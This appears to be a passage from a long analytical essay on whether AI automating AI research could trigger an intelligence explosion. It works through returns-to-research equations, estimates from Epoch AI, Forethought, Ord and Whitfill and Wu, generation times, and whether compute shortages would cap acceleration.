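The first human-level system might also be unusually expensive to run. Models often do better on hard problems when they spend longer reasoning or try many solutions. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a system needs 100 times as much computing for each task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies. The 1.4 million workers in the table above would become 14,000. Each might at first cost more than employing a person, which would give researchers and governments time to study the system before it spread.

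That delay might be short. Developers can train a new model to give directly the answers that an older one reached through long, compute-heavy reasoning. DeepMind did this repeatedly with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The method moves computation from running the model back into training. If running costs also kept falling at least ninefold a year, a 100-fold cost penalty would disappear in about two years.

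Long jobs also reduce how much text the same chips can write, because the model has to keep more text in memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million when each request came with 128,000 tokens of material. Engineers are also reducing the memory needed. *DeepSeek-V4* needs a tenth of the working memory its predecessor did to keep track of a million tokens of text.

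Running each copy faster reduces the total output of the same hardware. Dean gives an example of 1,000 powerful chips that might exist in 2027. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second choice makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by about 93 percent. A project that wanted very fast thinkers would therefore have far fewer of them than the headline figures.

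Running new copies would also take chips away from paying customers or experiments, a real but probably bearable loss. In Dean's forecast, a leading company in early 2027 runs 300,000 copies at about 20 times human thinking speed on only 6 percent of its computing power. The company could also rent more, since the five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

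### An overhang created by a pause

Hardware could still run far ahead of software if developers stopped training stronger models while factories kept making chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two rival countries and assumes that their computing power doubles every six months throughout. A proposal from the AI Futures Project includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. At Gan's rate, computing power would double ten times in those five years, growing by a factor of 1,024, the same increase as over the 20-year delay in the earlier example. Gan also assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so progress would resume about 32 times faster than when it stopped.

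That rate may be too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would make about 100-fold over five years. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they had no new models to train.

The growing stock of chips would make the agreement harder to keep. In Gan's example, a country six months behind the leader could secretly catch up in 12 months if it started cheating as soon as the pause began. If it started two years into the pause, it would need less than six months. Limiting the number of chips as well as the training would make catching up slower. The 2010 blog post discusses deliberately slowing Moore's law for a similar reason, but expresses doubt that anyone would want to.

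## When AI that improves AI software would speed itself up

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out how much each machine would improve on the one that designed it. If each gain is smaller than the one before, later machines may never be much more capable than the first.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as three premises, so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny:

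1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

All three assume that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, used "soon" to mean within decades, though he thought years was also a reasonable guess for the last step.

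The case for the second premise is that engineers can usually extend a method that has just worked. If machine learning produces human-level AI, a better learning algorithm or a longer training run should produce something above human level. But making a brain emulation more accurate would not make it cleverer than the brain it copies. Chalmers expected emulations to help people find another method that they could extend.

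The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, so that a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain and then to a 2.5 percent gain, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

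Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising objection, but replied that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of machine, since a hundred steps within one family of designs might be enough. The argument also needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, rather than a single scale of intelligence. Other abilities will rise to the extent that they depend on that one. Scientific skill probably would, but it is less clear that wisdom would.

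### Three kinds of growth

Carl Shulman had already written down an equation for the missing quantity, in a guest post during Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate. The post was about emulated researchers, but the equation works equally well for software AI. It has three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years of work done so far
- *h* is the amount of hardware
- *e* is efficiency, the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run

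The hardware runs *h* × *e* researchers, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

Efficiency depends on knowledge, because the researchers are working on ways to run more researchers. Shulman did not specify the form of that dependence. A simple choice is to make efficiency, *e*, proportional to knowledge, *s*, raised to the power *r*, where *r* is the returns to software research. Efficiency then doubles *r* times each time knowledge doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient, and if *r* is 0.5, it makes the software only about 41 percent more efficient.

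To see whether growth speeds up, compare one doubling of efficiency with the next. For *e* to double, *s* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing it. The time for a doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When *r* is below 1, this factor is above 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If the first one takes a year, the equation gives:

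| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2 that takes six years instead of ten, which is faster but hardly an explosion. The difference grows later because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 9.2 years at *r* = 1.2, and into 3.4 years at *r* = 2. No real process reaches infinity, so the equation must stop applying before then.

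Hardware affects the speed but not which of the three cases applies. Ten times as much hardware makes every doubling take a tenth of the time, so the ratio between one doubling and the next stays the same. Shulman claimed a larger effect, writing that steady doubling would need a different relation between *e* and *s* for every value of *h*, that self-improvement would slow to a crawl with much less hardware, and that it would explode immediately with ten times more. But if efficiency follows a power of knowledge, extra hardware can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. It could still feel like an explosion, since ten times as much would cut the 53 years in the top row to about five.

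Shulman's claim is closer to the truth while people still do much of the research. Suppose a project has 1,000 human researchers and enough hardware to run 10 AI researchers. Doubling the AI's efficiency adds 10 researchers, or 1 percent, so the feedback is negligible. If the hardware can run 100,000 AI researchers, the same improvement nearly doubles the workforce. The feedback therefore needs a lot of hardware to become significant, and whether it then accelerates or fades depends on *r*.

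### What the records show

Economists use a more general equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe research across a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *E* is the current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much a field gains from having more people working at once. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the staff only doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's work. The returns to research are *r* = λ/β, and Shulman's equation is the case where λ is 1.

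If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A* to the power λ − β, which rises over time only if λ is larger than β, and so only if *r* is above 1.

Nobody has to measure β and λ separately to estimate *r*. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the effect of extra effort must have exactly balanced the effect of harder problems, and it follows that

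r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort.

In a field where efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

The best records come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its volunteers test each proposed change and log how much stronger each accepted change makes the program. Epoch AI converted those gains in strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the result is evidence against acceleration but does not rule it out.

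Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate was above 1 in all four. But Epoch AI had only a single average growth rate and a count of the people publishing papers for each field, so these estimates are very uncertain, and it gives the chess result more weight. Some of the figures also measure the wrong thing. The computer vision figure, for example, measures the computing power needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

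For the United States economy as a whole, *r* is much lower. Bloom and colleagues put it at about 0.32, and Epoch AI's attempt to reproduce their result gave about 0.25. At 0.3, each doubling would take five times as long as the one before. By comparison, software research is unusually productive, and it is close to the borderline between the three cases.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models in two ways. When they counted papers, *r* came out above 1, and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. But counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For instance, the shortcuts between layers in language models owe a great deal to research on computer vision.

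Their second method used OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency was growing about threefold a year, staff 2.3-fold and spending on computing 3.7-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. With the growth rates as natural logarithms, this gives

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This figure is for a company whose staff and computing power grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only the AI workforce would grow. On Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, that would have a third of the effect, which lowers the figure to about 0.32. The same correction also brings all their other estimates below 1. There is a separate dispute about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back that much.

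### Adjusting the estimates

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI could well accelerate once it had taken over AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden then worked out a value of *r* for that situation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They began with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
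|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI smarter, which is worth more than extra copies | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example with better tools | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware opens up | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
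| Improvements will be harder to find by about 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment is based on some data, while the others are mostly judgement. Epoch AI found that efficiency in recognising images doubled every nine months. OpenAI, which looked only at the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months.

The doubling in the first row matters most. It combines an estimate of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments with one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the final figure would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. The conclusion therefore depends on how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth.

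As a check, Forethought also estimates *r* using only gains in how efficiently AI runs, leaving out gains in intelligence, and gets a value between 1 and 2. But this check omits the last three corrections in the table, which together cut the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. The same proportional cut would lower the check's result to between 0.3 and 0.6.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, started from language models instead. His rough inputs were software improving 3.5-fold a year, computing power growing fourfold and the effective research workforce growing 1.6-fold, with 40 percent of the weight on computing. After a reader corrected the arithmetic, these inputs gave an *r* of 0.9 for a workforce that grows on fixed hardware. Davidson replied that each doubling of training efficiency was equivalent to about two doublings of the workforce, which would raise *r* to 1.8. Greenblatt then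 raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from software alone from about 50 percent to about 60, using the same historical inputs but a higher value for a smarter workforce.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after full automation. In their scenario an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's hardware stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. Each run of the program draws four numbers at random:

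| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input allows for crowding and for limited computing power. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^p, so at the middle value it rises by only 23 percent. The length of each doubling then changes by a factor of

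2^(p × (1/r − 1)),

which is Shulman's case when *p* is 1. A low *p* makes both acceleration and slowing much gentler. At the middle values the factor is 0.97 instead of 0.89. Even if *r* never fell, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress itself had doubled.

The main results were:

| Amount of AI progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
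|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

About three years passed between GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, and the first ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Forethought thinks that thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works. Its forecast falls between those of people who doubt that software alone could improve more than tenfold in such a burst and those of people, including Bostrom, who have found a transition of days or weeks plausible.

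The feedback loop has very little effect on the one-year results because acceleration in some runs nearly cancels out slowing in others. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from computing power, so with fixed hardware, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. Without the feedback loop, achieving that within one year would take an immediate speed-up of 6. The chance of drawing a speed-up greater than 6 is 60 percent, close to the 57 percent in the results. Ten years of overall progress would take a speed-up of 20, and the chance of drawing more than that is 17 percent, compared with 18 percent in the results.

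The feedback loop matters more for short bursts of progress. Without it, the immediate speed-up would give only about a 21 percent chance of three years' progress in four months, half the simulated figure. Ten years' progress in four months would require software to progress 60 times as fast as before, which no simulation run can reach without accelerating.

So the estimate of the immediate speed-up deserves at least as much attention as *r*. Davidson's sources surveyed five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would be 10 times as fast when they judged the total directly, and 28 times as fast when they judged each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gave 15. An analysis for *AI 2027* gave 5 for AI that codes very well and 417 for AI that also surpasses the best researchers. Forethought chose a lower central estimate, 8, partly because weaker AI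 would already have found the easiest improvements. These are all guesses about a workforce nobody had seen. The speed-ups that AI companies have since observed are a separate kind of evidence.

Forethought also ran a version in which automation arrives gradually, starting from the AI of 2025. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 percent, probably because this version starts with a higher *r* (1.7) and more room for improvement, as the early gains have yet to happen.

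A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that it used 40 pages of technical machinery to reach the inputs to a simple function. The complaint is fair insofar as readers may mistake the machinery for evidence. In the same discussion, a defender of the model thought that a week of research and interviews could substantially improve its estimate of how far software is from its limits. That is very little work for such an important input. To its credit, Forethought calls the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", asks readers not to trust the exact numbers and lets them enter their own. Because the inputs are laid out, readers can find the guess they disagree with, which is harder to do with a forecast made without a model.

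### The time each round takes

In Shulman's equation and Jones's, every improvement feeds back immediately. A real company first has to find the improvement, train or adjust a model, test it and put it to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one cycle of this loop takes the generation time. Ord compares the loop to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

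If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, such as a day, only a limited number of rounds can happen in a year, so growth can't reach infinity by any particular date, however much each round adds. To reach infinity by some date, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total time is finite. Rounds of 1 year, then a half, then a quarter and so on would all fit within two years. Rounds of 1 year, then a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on would take an unlimited time in total, even though each is shorter than the last.

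Ray Solomonoff described the first kind of series in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then AI running on those computers takes over designing them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. As Ord notes, this is impossible because factories can't produce a new generation of chips in an afternoon.

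In the standard equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that with a lower limit on the generation time, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the next, its growth rate would be rising, but the pattern could continue for ever without reaching infinity. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for a different exponent, equal to 1 + λ − β in Jones's terms. Its threshold is also 1.)

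Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would start exponentially, at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work and each round of improvement got shorter, progress would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, it would settle into a new, much faster exponential. It would finally level off near some limit. The middle of this sequence could be dangerous even without further acceleration. If AI research ran at ten times its human speed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

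The time needed to train new models limits how short a generation can be. Forethought tested the effect of this limit by assuming that each time the pace of progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, and the company uses one doubling of software efficiency to shorten them. In a typical accelerating simulation, software efficiency might then have to double about six times, instead of five, before the pace doubled. None of the four probabilities changed by more than two percentage points.

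This test assumes that training can keep getting shorter. At 32 times the original pace, a three-month run would have to finish in under three days. Developers can improve some things without retraining, such as the tools around a model, and Ord notes that a round of such work may take only seconds. But he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. A minimum training time of a few weeks would be compatible with several years of progress in one year, but much harder to reconcile with an explosion that lasts days.

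### How much room there is

Software also has some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a physicist. As software approaches its limit, *r* must fall to zero. Forethought assumes that *r* falls by an equal amount with each doubling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress begins to slow. If it starts at 2, progress accelerates for half of the doublings. Forethought warns that the assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. *r* might collapse early because the next improvements need enormous experiments, or it might stay high until software is close to the limit.

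To estimate how much AI software could improve, Forethought first compares AI with a person. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, it learns about a ten-thousandth as efficiently. Allowing for uncertainty, AI would have to become between a hundred and a million times more efficient to match human learning.

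Human learning is itself probably far from the limit. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in perhaps 10⁹ pieces of experience in 30 years. Developers of language models use a rule of about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number, and by that rule the brain gets far too little data for its size. If the rule applied to brains, a system with a better balance between size and data could match a brain's performance while using between a tenth and a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Most people also spend little of their lives on focused study, and seldom with the best possible teacher. Evolution had to build brains from cells that send signals slowly and synapses that respond only to their neighbours.

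Multiplying these factors puts the limit between 4 and 14 powers of ten above human learning. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 because some factors may count the same gain twice. That makes the total distance between 6 and 16 powers of ten. For comparison, the largest improvement in training efficiency that Epoch AI has documented is about a hundredfold over three years. The argument that a lot of room remains is convincing, but the range comes from multiplying guesses.

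### Are the growth assumptions plausible?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Thorstad disputed the strong form of the claim, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argued that this claim relies on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had overcome the case for scepticism.

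One reason for scepticism is that ideas get harder to find, as the low *r* for the American economy shows. The equations already include this effect through β, and in the software records so far it has been weak enough to leave *r* near 1. But Forethought expects software to become more like other fields as it matures, and if *r* fell to the economy's 0.3, the feedback would die out almost immediately.

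Another objection is that nobody has shown that favourable returns would last. Chalmers answers that a limited number of steps is enough, but he doesn't show that AI can achieve even those. Ord's analysis gives some support to the sceptics here, because the returns over one stretch of progress don't determine the returns over the next. An *r* above 1 today would therefore be only weak evidence of an explosion to come. Ord suggests that regulators should consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which might give earlier warning.

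More efficient software also may not be more intelligent. Most of these models measure efficiency by how many researchers the hardware can run. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably make little difference to the world, and Ord says that models of this kind really describe a "labour explosion". If intelligence rises by one step each time efficiency grows tenfold, making software a thousand times as efficient would raise its intelligence by three steps, but nobody knows how many steps separate a good researcher from a superintelligence.

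The best answer is that AI researchers could choose to work on making AI more intelligent whenever that would help more than running more copies. A model that counts only copies would then give a minimum estimate, as Ord points out. Greenblatt, quoted by Forethought, guesses that a millionfold gain in effective computing might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. That would turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million well beyond that level. But this guess depends on efficiency gains continuing to improve ability at about the same rate as in recent years.

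Thorstad's criticism is therefore strongest against Chalmers's third premise, which requires good returns to continue through a very large amount of improvement and to turn into greater intelligence. It is much weaker against the claim that AI research would run several times faster for a year or two, because the immediate speed-up could be enough for that even if *r* were below 1.

Better statistics on past research are unlikely to settle where *r* lies. All the estimates extrapolate from periods when the workforce grew at most a few-fold a year to a situation where it grows a thousandfold. Jones's equation sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite staff would finish everything immediately, when in fact they would still have to wait for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill recommend running experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers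 different computing budgets and compare what they discover. Another would test whether improvements that work in small models also work in large ones, though a full test would need as much computing power as the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

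## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration

Researchers can't tell whether a new training algorithm works until they train a model with it, and every trial takes chips. In a software intelligence explosion, by definition, the stock of chips does not grow. A company might replace 1,000 researchers with a million AI systems, but it would have no more chips to test their ideas on. Most of the AI systems might then spend their time waiting for results.

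A shortage of computing power could limit progress even if good ideas stayed plentiful and *r*, the returns to software research, were above 1. The size of the effect depends on how far extra thinking can make up for experiments that researchers lack the computing power to run.

### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists often handle questions like this with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

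F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour by people or AI, and *F* is the research effort that the two produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power counts. For simplicity, *K* and *L* are both scaled to start at 1.

The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. When ρ is very negative they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses the same thing on another scale:

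σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by about σ percent. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

Suppose that γ is one half and *K* stays at 1. More labour then increases research effort as follows:

| Research labour | Effort at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | Effort at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Effort at ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) |
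|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | × 3.2 | × 2.8 | × 2.3 |
| × 1,000 | × 32 | × 10 | × 3.8 |
| × 1,000,000 | × 1,000 | × 24 | × 4.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | × 32 | × 4 |

The ceilings arise because *L* is raised to a negative power, so the labour term approaches zero as *L* grows. *F* then approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2⁵ = 32 when ρ is −0.2 and 2² = 4 when ρ is −0.5.

If software progress keeps pace with research effort, Forethought's three years of progress in one year would need a sixfold speed-up. The ceiling at ρ = −0.5 is too low for any number of AI researchers to achieve this, but at ρ = −0.2 a hundred times the labour would be enough. Ten years of progress in one year would need a 20-fold speed-up, which would take about 100,000 times the labour at ρ = −0.2.

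If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, the ceilings fall from 32 and 4 to about 7.6 and 2.3.

Whitfill and Wu also work out when growth would keep accelerating indefinitely. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of the weight must exceed 1, so with a one-third share *r* would have to be above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

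These conditions apply to the long run. A 32-fold ceiling does not meet the last one, but software progress at close to 32 times its former pace would still transform the field within months, before harder problems slowed it down again.

### What AI companies bought

One way to estimate σ is to look at what companies buy when prices change. For a company that keeps its costs down, the formula implies

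ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + a constant.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, though the figures for Anthropic and DeepSeek cover only a few years each. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. For wages, they used the total staff costs in DeepMind's accounts and in OpenAI's early ones, and filled the gaps with figures from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of computing, they used the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using.

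The least reliable figure is the computing power used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024. They assumed the same ratio for every company in every year.

They then estimated σ in two ways. The first treats an experiment as simply a quantity of computation and gave a σ of 2.58, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models of the day and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes. Even after Whitfill and Wu allowed for the guesswork in their data, the two estimates were more than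 two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides. Every variation they tried produced the same split.

To see how one choice can do this, suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger, and a company ends up using 1,000 times as much computing power per employee.

- Counted as computation, the input became ten times cheaper and the company used 1,000 times as much. Since 1,000 is 10³, σ is 3.
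- Counted as experiments at full scale, each one needs 1,000 times the computation at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times more. Each employee still has the same number of experiments. A hundredfold rise in price changed nothing, so σ is 0.

The two cases involve the same purchases but differ in whether a result from a small model still counts as evidence when the best models are 1,000 times larger.

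The second estimate also fixes research computing at a third of training computing. This in effect assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two sources may define research differently. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the constant would absorb the error, but if the true ratio drifted over the decade, the answer would change.

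Whitfill and Wu see reasons to favour each version. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should have left σ roughly unchanged. Instead, σ collapsed. This is a reason to lean towards the second version, though a weak one because the data cover so few companies. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which described their 2025 findings as inconclusive in its paper.

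### Getting more from each experiment

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's simulation, has questioned the evidence for low values of σ, among other replies to the objection. Before Whitfill and Wu, the main estimates came from manufacturing plants, and it is unclear why machine tools and factory workers should resemble chips and researchers. Also, no factory has multiplied its workforce a thousandfold while keeping the same machines. These are good reasons to distrust a precise ceiling of 4 or 32, but they don't show that the true ceiling is higher.

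Davidson also argues that researchers could run smaller experiments. If a company can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of full size, it can run 1,000 times as many trials on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility and point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the long-run conditions, since human researchers already work with small models. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. But even a single improvement could be valuable in the short run. If AI researchers could learn as much as people do from experiments a tenth of the size, the ceiling would rise tenfold.

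Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. One of their inventions, Muon, a method for adjusting a network's numbers during training, is now widely used (METR 2026).

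Other ideas don't carry over from small models to large ones. A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some ideas also work only at large scale. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory that tested only small models might have discarded the idea.

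AI systems doing research could also choose their experiments better. A person with a week to plan an experiment may think of three designs, while a thousand AI systems could compare hundreds and run the most informative one. Kwa (2026) describes a game in which three METR researchers pretended to have AI that could do 200-hour tasks. Writing code took almost no time, so the players expected experiments, data from people and feedback from colleagues to take up most of a project. Kwa imagined a project in which AI agents did eight hours of work spread over six weeks. But one player, Tom Cunningham, thought that agents could often predict an experiment's result or a colleague's comments, which would reduce the waiting. Nobody ran real experiments in the game, so it shows only where experienced researchers expect delays.

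Another reply is that better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If a company doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow together, so σ hardly matters, and acceleration again depends on whether *r* is above 1.

This works only if experiments can stay at a fixed level of ability. If they have to keep up with the best models, the gain cancels out, because the same improvement makes those models more capable and so raises the standard for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. A company could avoid this problem for a while by holding its best model at one level of ability and reducing the computing power needed to run it. It could then run a vast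 number of AI researchers, none cleverer than before, and put them all to work on developing a more capable model.

### Improvements that need large models

A fixed stock of chips also limits how large a model the company can train, and many past software improvements were worth much more in large models than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the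 separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. The older network, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, which replaced it after 2017, can compare all the pieces at once. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest standard of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. By extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

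A large part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from using two old ideas on ever larger computers. If so, historical estimates of *r* count some of the gains from growing computing power as the result of research, and they are too high for a world where that growth has stopped. Forethought multiplied *r* by 9/16 to account for a similar effect, but these results suggest that a larger reduction may be needed.

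The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion for each token. The Epoch AI essay in effect calls the extrapolation "heroic" because it covers about five powers of ten. The essay also points out that AI improved considerably over the previous year even though training runs didn't grow much.

A software explosion would also start on the largest clusters ever built. If AI researchers discovered something as important as the transformer, they would immediately get its full benefit at that scale. Recognising the discovery would be difficult, because an idea that helps only large models may need a large experiment to detect.

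The essay weighs this against a higher estimate of software progress. Its author now thinks that software has been improving about tenfold a year, where earlier estimates of *r* had assumed threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that roughly doubles *r*. The author still concludes that an explosion is less likely than it had seemed, mainly because researchers would probably have already found large gains that need no extra computing power if they were easy to find. The essay gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. The argument about easy gains is fair for human researchers, but it is weaker for a workforce thousands of times larger.

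### Whether training data would run short

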